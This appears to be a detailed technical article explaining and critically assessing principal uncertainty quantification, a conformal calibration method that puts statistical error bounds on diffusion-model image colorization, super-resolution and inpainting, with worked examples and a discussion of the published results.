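# Principal uncertainty quantification for image restoration, by Yaniv Romano and colleagues

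## Uncertainty in restored images and Romano's route to the problem

Image restoration recovers a picture from a damaged or incomplete measurement of it, such as a gray photograph that needs color or a scene with a piece missing. Current software produces sharp, convincing results but rarely indicates how far they may be from the truth. Principal uncertainty quantification (PUQ) puts statistical limits on that difference. Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*. They tested it on photographs of faces, which they colorized, enlarged and filled in where parts were missing, but did not test it on noise removal or medical images.

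PUQ combines research on generative models that can produce many different restorations of the same picture with a branch of statistics that corrects a model's error limits using cases with known answers. Yaniv Romano, a researcher at the Technion in Haifa, had worked on both image restoration and this kind of statistics before PUQ.

### Many pictures behind one measurement

A color image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), while a gray image has one. A common conversion to gray adds 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pure red hat and a green hat of about half brightness both come out at 0.30, so nobody can tell from the gray value which color the hat was. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) gives grass, sky and a ladybug as examples of things whose colors a viewer can guess from context, but notes that many other objects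 could plausibly have several colors. *Multimodal Image Colorization* (2026) still lists this ambiguity as a central challenge of the field.

Recovering an unknown image from such a measurement is called an inverse problem. Enlarging a small image (super-resolution) is another. In the PUQ experiments, each pixel of the small image is the average of a block of 16 original pixels, and many different blocks have the same average. Filling in a missing area (inpainting) is a third, where the measurement contains only the surroundings of the missing pixels.

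More than one true image y could have produced the measurement x, so a probability distribution is a fuller answer than a single restored image. This distribution of possible true images given the measurement is called the posterior, written P(y | x). It is a distribution over whole images, so it captures how pixels depend on each other. For example, if one pixel of the hat is red, its neighbors are almost certainly red too.

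Nobody can write the posterior of a photograph as a formula. Even a small color image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. But a posterior sampler, which is a generative model, can draw candidate restorations from an approximate posterior. PUQ can use any such sampler. The published version uses SR3, a diffusion model that Saharia, Ho and colleagues introduced in *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (2021).

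A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise. During training, the developers add varying amounts of random noise to true images, and the network learns to remove it with the measurement as a second input. To restore a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise. At each step, it feeds the current noisy image and the measurement to the network and uses the output to make the image a little cleaner. For super-resolution, as *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) explains, the program first enlarges the small image by ordinary interpolation and then stacks it onto the noisy image as extra channels at every step. The measurement therefore guides the whole process, and the random numbers (the noise seed) determine whatever the measurement leaves open, so the hat may come out red with one seed and green with another.

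Such candidates look real. Saharia and colleagues asked people to judge eightfold enlargements of faces and reported a "fool rate" close to 50%, so viewers did little better than chance at telling them from real photographs. A sampler this good can invent a detail that no viewer would question. Its samples also do not always match the measurement. *Language-based Image Colorization* (2025) notes that random diffusion sampling makes it hard to keep the colors precisely aligned with the gray input. The spread among the candidates is a useful estimate of the uncertainty, but it comes from the same model whose reliability is in doubt.

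### Romano and calibration on held-out data

Romano came to this problem from image processing. He earned his doctorate in electrical engineering at the Technion in 2017 under Michael Elad, and many of his papers from that period are about removing noise from images or enlarging them. He and Peyman Milanfar invented RAISR, an enlargement technique that Google used in its Pixel 2 phones. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with the statistician Emmanuel Candès and worked on conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error limits to the output of any predictive model. He is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Technion.

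Romano's best-known work from his Stanford years, *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019), shows how calibration works in the simplest case, where the unknown is a single number. The method starts with a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit, say the 5th and 95th percentiles. It then uses a calibration set of examples that have known answers and were not used in training. Each example's score is how far the true value lies outside the predicted interval, and is negative if the value lies inside. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, the method takes the 901st smallest score and moves both limits outward by that amount, or inward if the score is negative. For any model and any data, the corrected interval contains the true value of a new example with probability at least 90%, provided that the example comes from the same population as the calibration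 set.

The examples must be ones the model was not trained on, because its errors on training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. The correction does not improve a poor model's predictions, so its intervals end up wide. The advantage of Romano and colleagues' method over the standard conformal method was shorter intervals. In a simulation where some cases were much harder to predict than others, their intervals had an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the standard method, with about 91% coverage for both.

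*The Washington Post* used the technique to project the outstanding votes on election night in 2020, an example Romano (2025) gives in his Technion talk *Statistics-Powered Safe ML*. His slides show the general scheme as a "prediction layer" of machine learning surrounded by a "protection layer" of statistical testing. The stated goal is to put precise error bounds on a model's predictions without having to understand its inner workings. He was already pursuing this goal in 2020, when a Technion notice for an earlier lecture described statistical tools that a user can wrap around any "black-box" algorithm (Technion, 2020).

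### Learn then Test

A restored image contains thousands of numbers, and a user may accept a few misses among them, so scoring the whole image as a hit or a miss is too crude. The usual replacement is a loss, a score for each image that is high when the prediction is poor, such as the share of pixels whose true value falls outside the predicted interval. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the risk as the average of this loss over all the images the method might be used on. The calibration set gives only an estimate of this average, which can be too low if the set is small or happens to contain easy images.

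PUQ handles this with Learn then Test (LTT), a procedure that Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès and colleagues introduced in *Learn then Test* (2021). Romano was not a co-author of that paper. The user first picks two levels. Alpha is the highest acceptable average loss, and delta is the highest acceptable probability that the calibration gives a false assurance. The user also lists a grid of candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. A setting might be a factor for stretching every interval, such as 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2.

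For each setting, the program then averages the loss over all the calibration images. It tests the hypothesis that the setting's true risk is above alpha by calculating a p-value, which is an upper limit on the probability of measuring an average this low if the hypothesis were true. If the p-value is small enough, the program rejects the hypothesis and the setting passes.

Each additional setting tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, makes every test stricter by dividing delta by the number of settings. A less strict remedy is to fix the order in advance, for instance from the widest intervals to the narrowest, test each setting at the full level delta, and stop at the first failure. Either way, with probability at least 1 − delta, every setting that passes has a true risk of at most alpha. The user can therefore pick any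 of them, and PUQ picks the one with the smallest uncertainty region. If none passes, the procedure returns no setting.

To certify a risk level, the measured loss must fall below it by a safety margin. Under a plain Hoeffding bound, a standard inequality for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, this margin is √(ln(1/delta) / 2n), where n is the number of calibration images. The main PUQ experiments use 1,000 calibration images with alpha and delta both at 0.1. The margin is then √(2.303 / 2,000), or about 0.034, so a setting needs a measured loss under about 0.066 to certify a risk of 0.1. If the user tests 100 settings with the Bonferroni correction, the margin grows to about 0.059 and the measured loss must stay under 0.041. The sharper inequality that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend allows a higher measured loss, about 0.08 for a single test with 1,000 images.

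Earlier calibration methods of this kind could adjust only one setting and required the loss to fall steadily as that setting grew. LTT has neither restriction and can control several risks at once. The versions of PUQ that keep only a few directions of variation need that ability because they must limit two kinds of error together.

### Intervals for each pixel

Romano brought calibration to images a year before PUQ. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022, with Romano as last author) trains a network to output a restored image and, for every pixel, the distances from the restored value to the lower and upper ends of an interval. It multiplies all these distances by one factor, chosen on the calibration set so that on average at least 90% of the true pixel values fall inside their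 intervals. The paper compares four ways of predicting the distances on microscope images of white blood cells and on knee scans. Predicting percentiles, as in conformalized quantile regression, did best.

The intervals vary with the content of an image. In a test on electron microscope pictures of a fruit fly's brain, they shrank to zero at every fourth pixel, where the low-resolution input already contained the true value. But covering 90% of all pixels is a loose requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method could meet it with tight intervals on the easy pixels while missing all the difficult ones, so they also report how the errors are spread across narrow and wide intervals.

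Horwitz and Hoshen (2022), in *Conffusion*, applied the same guarantee to diffusion models. They first tried the obvious approach, which is to draw many candidates for each image and take the 5th and 95th percentiles at each pixel. This gave tighter intervals than the earlier method, but they drew 200 candidates per image with 200 denoising steps each, or 40,000 runs of the network for one picture. As an alternative, they briefly retrained the diffusion model to output both limits in a single run. For inpainting, the retrained model produced the narrowest intervals of all, although its error rate was slightly above the permitted level. They calibrated on only 200 images, for which the Hoeffding margin is about 0.076, and they used the same images to tune other settings, which the guarantee does not strictly allow.

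PUQ criticizes the shape of the uncertainty region that both methods produce. For example, two neighboring pixels on the hat might always have the same brightness, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The pixelwise method gives each the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which is correct for each pixel alone. Together, the two intervals form a square, but the true pairs all lie on its diagonal, so the square includes impossible pairs such as 0.2 and 0.8. With thousands of pixels, almost the whole box consists of such impossible combinations, which would look like speckled hats. Belhasin and colleagues call this an exaggerated volume of uncertainty. To remedy it, they place the intervals along the directions in which the candidate images vary.

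Horwitz and Hoshen concede a related weakness. If the hat is either dark or bright but never in between, a single interval must cover both possibilities and the empty range between them. This problem is separate from correlation between pixels, and rotating the axes does not by itself remove it.

### Intervals for hair color and expression

Another way to account for the links between pixels is to give intervals for attributes of what the image shows, instead of for pixels. *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces* (Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022), which Romano also co-wrote, argues that pixelwise intervals are of little use to someone who wants to know whether a scan shows a tumor and how large it is. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture.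 In a disentangled latent space, each number controls one attribute, such as hair color or expression. An encoder takes a damaged photograph and predicts a value and an interval for each attribute. After the intervals are calibrated, the generator turns the two ends of an interval into pictures, so a viewer can see the same child with the faintest and the broadest smile that fit the photograph.

Belhasin and colleagues raise five objections to this approach. The number of latent dimensions is fixed and cannot adapt to the difficulty of the task. The method handles only whole images, not patches. Because the mapping from latent code to image is nonlinear, the size of the uncertainty region in the image itself is nearly impossible to compute. The conversion also loses part of the image, which the guarantee does not cover. Finally, the latent axes describe the content of an image, which need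 not be where the uncertainty lies. They conclude that an experimental comparison is impossible, so there are no figures comparing the two methods.

The loss of information is the most serious problem. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues train and calibrate on faces that the generator itself produced, because they know the true code only for those, and a real face may have no exact code. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee clean separation of the attributes. The objection about size is weaker, since it mostly shows that the older method does not fit PUQ's own criterion. PUQ also gives up an advantage of the latent approach, whose axes correspond to attributes that people have names for, whereas a user of PUQ has to look at each direction and work out what it changes.

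Romano worked with Elad, his doctoral adviser, again on the PUQ paper. It lists Romano at the Technion's computer science department, and Daniel Freedman, Ehud Rivlin and Elad at Verily Life Sciences in Israel. The first author, Omer Belhasin, has both affiliations. Verily also funded Romano's research group from 2022 to 2024, which includes the year of the paper.

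## How the method builds and calibrates an uncertainty region

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the posterior is Gaussian. Each pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between the two is 0.9, so when one is brighter than expected, the other usually is too. The central 90% of a Gaussian lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so the pixelwise method gives each pixel an interval of length 0.329. The two intervals form a square with an area of 0.108.

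PUQ measures the same two pixels along the principal components of their distribution, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the image varies along them. Moving along the first changes both pixels by the same amount, and moving along the second makes one brighter and the other darker. The standard deviation is 0.1 × √1.9, or about 0.138, along the first and 0.1 × √0.1, or about 0.032, along the second. The 90% intervals are then about 0.453 and 0.104 long, and they form a tilted rectangle with an area of 0.047, less than half that of the square. The first interval is longer than either pixel interval, so the reduction in area comes entirely from the second. The total variance is the same as when measured pixel by pixel, but the first component accounts for 95% of it and the second for 5%.

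This comparison slightly favors the rectangle. Each interval contains its own true value 90% of the time, but both do so together about 86% of the time for the square and 81% for the rectangle. Widening the rectangle until it also reaches 86% increases its area to about 0.057, still roughly half that of the square. The rectangle's advantage grows with the correlation. There is none at zero correlation, and at 0.99 the original rectangle has only 14% of the square's area.

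### From candidates to intervals

These variances and correlations are unknown for a real photograph, so PUQ estimates them from samples. The user chooses K, and PUQ runs the diffusion model K times on the same measurement with different noise seeds. It writes each candidate as a column of d numbers, where d is the number of values in the image, and averages the columns. The average, μ, estimates the posterior mean and becomes the center of the uncertainty region. It may not look like any of the candidates. For example, if half of them have a red hat and half a green one, the hat in the average is brown.

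The program then subtracts μ from every candidate and applies the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a table of numbers, to the resulting table of d rows and K columns. This produces K perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a singular value σ. The square of a singular value is proportional to the variance of the candidates along that direction. Dividing it by the sum of all the squares gives the direction's weight:

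wᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

In the two-pixel example, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Each direction has as many entries as the image, so a viewer can add more or less of it to μ and see what changes. For one colorized portrait, Belhasin and colleagues show that the first direction mainly changes the color of a hat, the second the background and the third the clothes.

Finally, the program measures how far each candidate lies from μ along each direction and takes the alpha/2 and 1 − alpha/2 quantiles of these distances. With alpha at 0.1 and 100 candidates, this leaves out about five candidates at each end. If lᵢ is the distance from the mean down to the lower quantile and uᵢ the distance up to the higher one, the interval along component i (Equation 1 in the paper) is

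[vᵢ·μ − lᵢ, vᵢ·μ + uᵢ]

Here vᵢ·μ is the position of the mean image along the direction vᵢ. The two distances can differ, so an interval may reach further to one side. An image belongs to the uncertainty region if its position along every direction falls within that direction's interval. If each direction were a single pixel, the same formula would give the pixelwise intervals, so the older approach is a special case. The paper's sampling algorithm stores the lower quantile as a signed number, normally negative, whereas Equation 1 subtracts a positive distance, so an implementation has to account for the difference in sign.

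The estimated components depend on which candidates were drawn. With few candidates and many dimensions, the decomposition tends to overstate the spread along the first components and understate it along the last ones. The directions may also be unstable. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components*, Nehme, Yair and Michaeli (2023) trained a network to predict the first five components directly. For enlarged and filled-in faces, they compared these with components computed from 100 candidates per image and found that the two sets of directions were typically almost perpendicular. They attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, in which many directions have roughly the same variance, so their order is nearly arbitrary. PUQ users should therefore be careful about interpreting a single component unless its weight is well above the others.

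### E-PUQ: one factor for all intervals

The intervals so far describe only the diffusion model's candidates, so PUQ corrects them on the calibration set.

The exact version, E-PUQ, keeps all d components and multiplies every lᵢ and uᵢ by the same factor, lambda. For each calibration image, the program adds up the weights of the directions along which the true image falls outside its interval. This is the coverage loss (Equation 5):

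L(x, y; lambda) = Σ wᵢ · 1{vᵢ·y lies outside interval i}

The term 1{…} equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In the two-pixel example, missing only the long interval gives a loss of 0.95, and missing only the short one gives a loss of 0.05. A pixelwise loss would count both misses equally.

Belhasin and colleagues derive this loss from a more detailed one, which squares the distance by which the true image falls outside each interval, multiplies it by the variance along that direction and adds up the results. This sum measures how far the image lies outside the box, but it is awkward to compute and users wouldn't know what limit to set for it. They therefore replace each squared distance with 1 if the image falls outside the interval and 0 if it doesn't, then divide the sum by the total variance to get a number between 0 and 1. The simpler loss treats a true image just outside an interval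 the same as one far outside it.

PUQ chooses lambda with Learn then Test, which here limits the average coverage loss to alpha with high probability. For a new picture, PUQ draws candidates, computes their components and intervals, and multiplies the intervals by the stored lambda. If lambda were 1.2, the intervals in the two-pixel example would grow to 0.544 and 0.125, and the rectangle's area to 0.068.

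Calibration multiplies every interval by the same factor, whatever the picture or direction. The intervals themselves vary, so an easy picture still gets a smaller region than a difficult one. However, a single factor cannot correct an error in only one direction. If the diffusion model estimated the range of hat colors correctly but underestimated the range of background colors, calibration would have to widen both intervals.

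E-PUQ draws as many candidates as there are dimensions, so K equals d. The candidates' deviations from their average sum to zero, so d candidates can vary along at most d − 1 directions. The last interval has zero length, and multiplying it by a scaling factor leaves it at zero. Its weight is also zero, so it doesn't count toward the coverage loss. This hardly matters when there are 192 directions, but it matters more for a single color pixel, which has only three.

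### DA-PUQ: keeping only a few components

Even on small patches, E-PUQ produces more intervals than anyone could look at. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 256 separate patches of 8 by 8, with 192 directions each. This makes 49,152 intervals, exactly as many as the pixelwise method gives. The dimension-adaptive version, DA-PUQ, keeps only the first few components of each image. It introduces a threshold, lambda₁, and keeps the smallest number of components whose weights add up to at least that threshold (Equation 7):

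k(x; lambda₁) = the smallest k for which w₁ + … + w_k ≥ lambda₁

The program can calculate this number for a new picture because the weights come from the candidates and not from the unknown true image.

Equation 7 implies that images with more strongly correlated pixels need fewer components, but Belhasin and colleagues write that they receive more. With a threshold of 0.9, the two pixels with correlation 0.9 need one component, because it carries 95% of the variance. Two uncorrelated pixels with equal variance need both components, because each carries only half. The mistake appears in the first version, from May 2023, and in the revised paper, although an appendix to the revised paper correctly explains that colorization needs fewer components because its pixels are more strongly correlated. The mistake affects only the description, because the calibration uses the equation.

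Leaving out components has a cost. The region becomes a flat sheet in the space of images, with no thickness in the directions left out, and the true image generally lies somewhat off the sheet. DA-PUQ measures how far off with a second loss. It takes the difference between the true image and the mean, y − μ, and rebuilds it from the chosen components alone. It then lists the absolute error of each pixel value and takes the q-quantile of the list. This is the reconstruction loss (Equation 8):

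L₁(x, y; lambda₁) = the q-quantile, over all pixel values, of |Σ (vⱼ·(y − μ)) vⱼ − (y − μ)|

The sum runs over the chosen components. If the true brightnesses of the two pixels are 0.12 and 0.06 above the mean, the first component alone reconstructs both as 0.09 above the mean, an error of 0.03 at each pixel.

The user chooses q and the highest acceptable average loss, beta. In the experiments on 8 by 8 patches, q is 0.9 and beta is 0.05. If one image has a loss of exactly 0.05, 90% of its values are off by at most 5% of the full brightness range, or about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The remaining 10%, about 19 of the 192 values in a patch, may be off by any amount.

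Belhasin and colleagues considered two alternatives to the quantile. Summing the squared errors over the whole image would suit the singular value decomposition, but would not show how large the error is at any one place. Using the largest error would be easy to interpret, but a single pixel whose error is hard to reduce could force the method to keep many components, particularly in inpainting. The quantile is a compromise that the user can adjust.

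The reconstruction loss can be low even when the chosen components explain little of the uncertainty. If the average of the candidates is already close to the true image, there is little left to reconstruct, so almost any set of components will give a low loss.

The coverage loss (Equation 9) is the same as before, except that it includes only the chosen components and has its own stretching factor, lambda₂. The directions left out count as neither hits nor misses, so only the reconstruction loss accounts for them. The calibration must satisfy both limits at once (Equation 10):

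P(average L₁ ≤ beta and average L₂ ≤ alpha) ≥ 1 − delta

The outer probability refers to the random choice of calibration images. A higher threshold keeps more components, which usually reduces the reconstruction error but adds intervals that the true image could miss, so the intervals must be wider to compensate. DA-PUQ therefore tests pairs of settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough to calculate a p-value for each of the two losses and use the larger one, so a pair passes only if the evidence for both limits is strong enough.

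Certification is demanding because there are many combinations to test. A grid of 20 thresholds and 50 factors contains 1,000 pairs. With 1,000 calibration images, delta at 0.1 and a Bonferroni correction, the safety margin under the plain Hoeffding bound is about 0.068. This exceeds the limit of 0.05 on the reconstruction loss, so no pair could pass. With the sharper inequality that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend, a pair can pass if its measured loss is at most about 0.024.

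### RDA-PUQ: limiting the number of candidates

DA-PUQ shows the user fewer directions, but it must still draw all K candidates before discarding any. Choosing K by hand is difficult because calibration may fail with too few candidates, while too many waste computing time. The reduced version, RDA-PUQ, treats the number of candidates as a third setting. It multiplies the original K by a fraction, lambda₃, and rounds down, so a K of 100 and a fraction of 0.3 give 30 candidates.

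For every fraction, the program recomputes the mean, components, weights and intervals on each calibration image. It then searches over thresholds and stretching factors as in DA-PUQ, with the same two losses and limits. This takes more computation during calibration but can save a lot afterward. The number of candidate components is the same for every new image, but the number kept still varies.

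Fewer candidates give rougher components, which capture less of the difference between the true image and the mean. RDA-PUQ may therefore have to keep more components than DA-PUQ to stay under the same reconstruction limit. Users may still prefer RDA-PUQ if they have to process thousands of images, but may prefer DA-PUQ if they want two or three directions to look at.

### Patches or whole images

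PUQ can work on the whole image (global mode) or treat each small patch as a separate image (local mode). The patches in the experiments range from a single pixel (3 values) to 8 by 8 pixels (192 values). E-PUQ is feasible for any restoration task at these sizes. PUQ can exploit correlations even within a single pixel, whose red, green and blue values usually vary together.

Local mode ignores correlations between pixels in different patches. If a hat extends over ten patches, each patch gets its own region, and those regions don't capture the fact that the whole hat must be either red or green. Global mode can capture this with a single direction. But a full set of components for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels would contain about 2.4 billion numbers, and E-PUQ would need 49,152 candidates to compute them, so only DA-PUQ and RDA-PUQ are practical for whole pictures.

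Whether a few components are enough depends on the task. In colorization, the gray photograph already fixes the shapes and the uncertainty is mostly about the color of large areas, so a handful of directions can describe much of the variation. In super-resolution, the uncertainty concerns thousands of small details that vary more or less separately. Nehme and colleagues tested how much of the error five components capture in different tasks. They computed the average of 100 candidates from a diffusion sampler and removed the part of its error that lay along the first five components. For faces with the mouth area missing, the average error fell from 12.55 to 9.72 with one sampler. For fourfold enlargement with another sampler, it fell only from 8.43 to 8.38, so the five directions captured almost none of the error. Nehme and colleagues used different samplers and larger pictures than the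 PUQ experiments, but any method that describes an image with a few straight directions faces the same obstacle.

### The cost of drawing candidates

In global mode, most of the computing time goes into the diffusion model. Saharia and colleagues trained SR3 with 2,000 noise levels but limited restoration to at most 100 steps, each requiring one run of the network. At 100 steps, drawing 100 candidates for one picture takes 10,000 runs, and calibrating on 1,000 pictures takes 10 million. E-PUQ would take 4.9 million runs for one whole picture. Several processors can share the work because the candidates are independent, but the total number of runs stays the same. In local mode, a program that restores the whole picture can cut the same candidates into patches instead of generating new ones for each patch.

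With only K candidates, a standard shortened decomposition finds the K directions that matter in a number of operations proportional to dK². For a whole picture and 100 candidates, that is about 500 million operations. Belhasin and colleagues give a count proportional to d²K + d³, or more than 100 trillion operations for a whole picture, because their figure is for a method that computes all d directions.

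Other researchers regard the sampling as the method's main practical weakness. Nehme and colleagues, who cite PUQ as the source of the sampling approach, counted 2,000 to 457,000 network runs per image for 100 candidates, depending on the diffusion sampler. Their own network predicts the components in one run. Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, used diffusion samples to check their own components but called sampling impractical for real-world applications because it takes so much computation. Both papers promote faster alternatives and share an author, Tomer Michaeli, but the number of network runs supports their criticism.

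The method is slow because of its sampler, not its calibration, which needs only a mean, a set of directions, their weights and rough intervals. Belhasin and colleagues leave better ways of obtaining these to future work. A user could replace the diffusion model with a network that predicts the components directly, or with a faster generator such as a GAN. Diffusion models are several orders of magnitude slower than GANs, according to *pcaGAN* (2024). Either change would require a new calibration, because the stored settings correct the errors of one particular model.

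## What the guarantee promises and what the experiments show

After calibration, E-PUQ (the version that keeps every direction) satisfies the following guarantee (Equation 6):

P(average L ≤ alpha) ≥ 1 − delta

L is the weighted coverage loss. The average is over all future images from the same population, and the probability is over the random choice of calibration images. With alpha and delta both set to 0.1, calibration has at most a 10% chance of producing a stretching factor whose true average loss is above 0.1.

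The guarantee limits an average loss and does not give the probability that the whole true image lies inside the region. In the two-pixel example, suppose the true image always missed the short interval, which has 5% of the weight, and missed the long one in 5% of cases. The average loss would be 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, which is within the limit. Yet no true image would lie fully inside the rectangle, and fewer than half of the true positions would fall in their intervals. The bound allows this outcome, but nobody has measured it. Belhasin and colleagues summarize the guarantee as covering more than 1 − alpha of the true values along the components, which is correct only if each value counts by its weight.

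Even with a perfect sampler, the region would rarely contain a whole patch. If each of 192 independent intervals contains its true value 90% of the time, all 192 do so together about twice in a billion cases. The pixelwise guarantee has the same limitation. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) uses a stricter standard called joint coverage, which requires all intervals to contain their true values at once. For 192 independent, normally distributed directions, 90% joint coverage would require intervals about 2.1 times as long.

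### The case for weighting by variance

Belhasin and colleagues defend the weights in an appendix. They argue that leaving the box along a high-variance direction affects the image more, so the calibration should prioritize such directions. They acknowledge that intervals along these directions will therefore contain the true value more often than the others. This is reasonable if the diffusion model estimates the variances correctly, because a typical miss along a low-variance direction then changes the image very little.

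However, the weights come from the model's own candidates. Suppose the candidates for a portrait differ almost only in hat color, and the model never generates earrings. If the real person wears earrings, the true image differs from the mean along directions with almost no weight, so the coverage loss stays close to zero no matter how visible the earrings are. A pixelwise loss would count every affected pixel in full.

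Another weakness is that DA-PUQ, which keeps only a few directions per image, doesn't rescale their weights to total 1 when it adds them up in its coverage loss (Equation 9). If it keeps a single direction with a weight of 0.5, a miss adds only 0.5 to the loss, so a limit of 0.1 on the average loss lets the true image fall outside that direction's interval 20% of the time.

### Matching data and population averages

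Romano lists two limitations of conformal prediction, both of which apply to PUQ. The calibration and test data must come from the same distribution, and the guarantee holds only on average over the population that the calibration data represent.

The average loss can be acceptable even when the loss for one group is high. If the loss is 0.05 for 90% of faces and 0.55 for the other 10%, the average is 0.1. Romano names validity regardless of age, race or ethnicity as a goal, and says the obstacle is the number of labeled examples. Calibrating separately for a group that makes up a tenth of 1,000 calibration images would use only 100 images. The safety margin under the plain Hoeffding bound is then 0.107, which is too large to certify a limit of 0.1 even if the measured loss is zero. The sharper inequality used for Learn then Test could certify that limit if the measured loss were about 0.04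 or lower, compared with about 0.08 for 1,000 images.

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), including Romano, address this shortage in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* by adding synthetic examples to the calibration. Their method keeps a lower limit on coverage however poor the synthetic data are, and they report improvements with as few as 15 real examples. Their experiments cover image classification and tabular data, so they don't show how well the method would work for restored images.

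### How Belhasin and colleagues tested PUQ

Belhasin and colleagues trained a separate SR3 diffusion model for each task on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They picked 2,000 pictures at random from CelebA-HQ, another collection of faces, and each experiment used 100 random splits of these into 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. All pictures were 128 by 128 pixels. The models received a gray version for colorization, a 32 by 32 version for super-resolution, and a picture without its central 64 by 64 square for inpainting.

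The calibration and test faces come from the same pool, so they automatically meet the requirement of matching data. The training faces come from a different collection, which the guarantee permits. The experiments therefore show that calibration can work for a model trained on other photographs of faces, but they don't test what happens when new pictures differ from the calibration set.

For comparison, Belhasin and colleagues retrained two pixelwise methods with the same network architecture. One is the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, and the other is that of Horwitz and Hoshen. The main measure is the uncertainty volume (Equation 3), which is the geometric mean of the interval lengths over all dimensions. In the two-pixel example it is 0.329 for the square and 0.217 for the tilted rectangle. On patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with 192 values each, the average volumes were as follows:

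| Task | Angelopoulos and colleagues | Horwitz and Hoshen | E-PUQ | Angelopoulos and colleagues ÷ E-PUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorization | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.0023 | 70 |
| Super-resolution | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.013 | 7 |
| Inpainting | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.019 | 15 |

Belhasin and colleagues round these ratios to about 100 for colorization and about 10 for the other two tasks. The advantage grew with patch size, as expected if it comes from correlations between pixels. The E-PUQ intervals also varied more in length. A few along the leading components were wide, while most of the others were very short.

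### Is the comparison fair?

The methods' guarantees weight errors differently, although Belhasin and colleagues write that all the methods satisfy "the same statistical guarantees". Both pixelwise methods give every pixel the same weight in the coverage loss, so they must cover 90% of the pixel values on average. E-PUQ must cover directions that together carry 90% of the variance. The uncertainty volume gives every direction the same weight for all three methods. For E-PUQ, a short interval along a minor direction therefore reduces the volume as much as one along a major direction, but a miss along the minor direction adds almost nothing to the coverage loss.

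E-PUQ cannot fully exploit this, because it starts with the same quantiles along every direction and stretches all the intervals by the same factor. But it also estimates 192 spreads from only 192 candidates, which makes many of the minor intervals too short. To roughly estimate the size of this effect, suppose that a patch's 192 values are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the sampler reproduces this distribution perfectly. Rotating the axes then has no benefit, so a fair comparison should find equal volumes.

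By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the estimated spreads would still range from almost zero to about twice the true value, with a geometric mean of about 0.61 times the true value. The true image would fall outside roughly 30% of the intervals, mostly short ones, but the coverage loss would be only about 0.07. The region could therefore pass calibration without being stretched, even though its apparent 39% reduction in size from the pixelwise region is unjustified.

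For normally distributed candidates, the factor of 0.61 before calibration doesn't depend on how strongly the pixels are correlated. It would explain a ratio of about 1.6, much less than the observed ratios of 7 to 70. Most of the advantage must therefore have other causes, and correlation between pixels is the obvious one.

Colorization is a special case. If the conversion to gray is a fixed weighted sum of red, green and blue, the gray photograph determines that sum at every pixel, which fixes 64 of the 192 directions in a patch before any sampling. A perfect sampler would give these directions intervals of zero length, making the volume zero. With a real sampler, their length depends on how closely the candidates reproduce the gray input. If those 64 intervals were 100 times shorter than the rest, they alone would reduce the volume by a factor of 4.6. Pixelwise intervals for red, green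 and blue cannot represent this constraint, so the smaller volume is a real improvement. But a user could get much of it by switching to coordinates that separate brightness from color, without computing any principal components.

E-PUQ also differs from both baselines in two ways, because it uses new axes and takes its intervals from diffusion samples rather than from networks that predict the limits directly. Comparing it with pixelwise intervals computed from the same diffusion samples would isolate the effect of the axes. Horwitz and Hoshen had already tried such intervals, but the PUQ results do not include them.

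Belhasin and colleagues report coverage risks, interval sizes and volumes. They do not report coverage for each direction separately, so readers cannot tell how often the true image falls outside the intervals for the minor directions.

### Why the DA-PUQ volumes are so small

The volumes for DA-PUQ are far smaller, for example 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for colorized patches. Readers can infer almost nothing about the intervals' lengths from these volumes.

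DA-PUQ leaves most directions out, and Belhasin and colleagues set the interval lengths along them to zero. They justify this by assuming that the reconstruction error is negligible. But a box with even one side of zero length has no volume, so the geometric mean would always be zero. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the program adds a small constant, epsilon, to every length and subtracts it again at the end:

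volume ≈ exp((1/d) Σ ln(lengthᵢ + epsilon)) − epsilon

If k components have a typical length s and the other d − k have length zero, this becomes

volume ≈ epsilon · (exp((k/d) · ln(s/epsilon)) − 1)

Belhasin and colleagues set epsilon to 10⁻¹⁰. For whole colorized pictures, DA-PUQ keeps 2.2 components on average out of 49,152 dimensions. With s equal to 1, the exponent is 2.2/49,152 × 23.03, or about 0.00103, and the volume is about 1.0 × 10⁻¹³. The published value is 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. The same calculation comes close in the other experiments, although it uses nothing from the results except the average number of components:

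| DA-PUQ experiment | Components kept | Calculated volume (s = 1) | Published volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorization, 8 by 8 patches | 1.6 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
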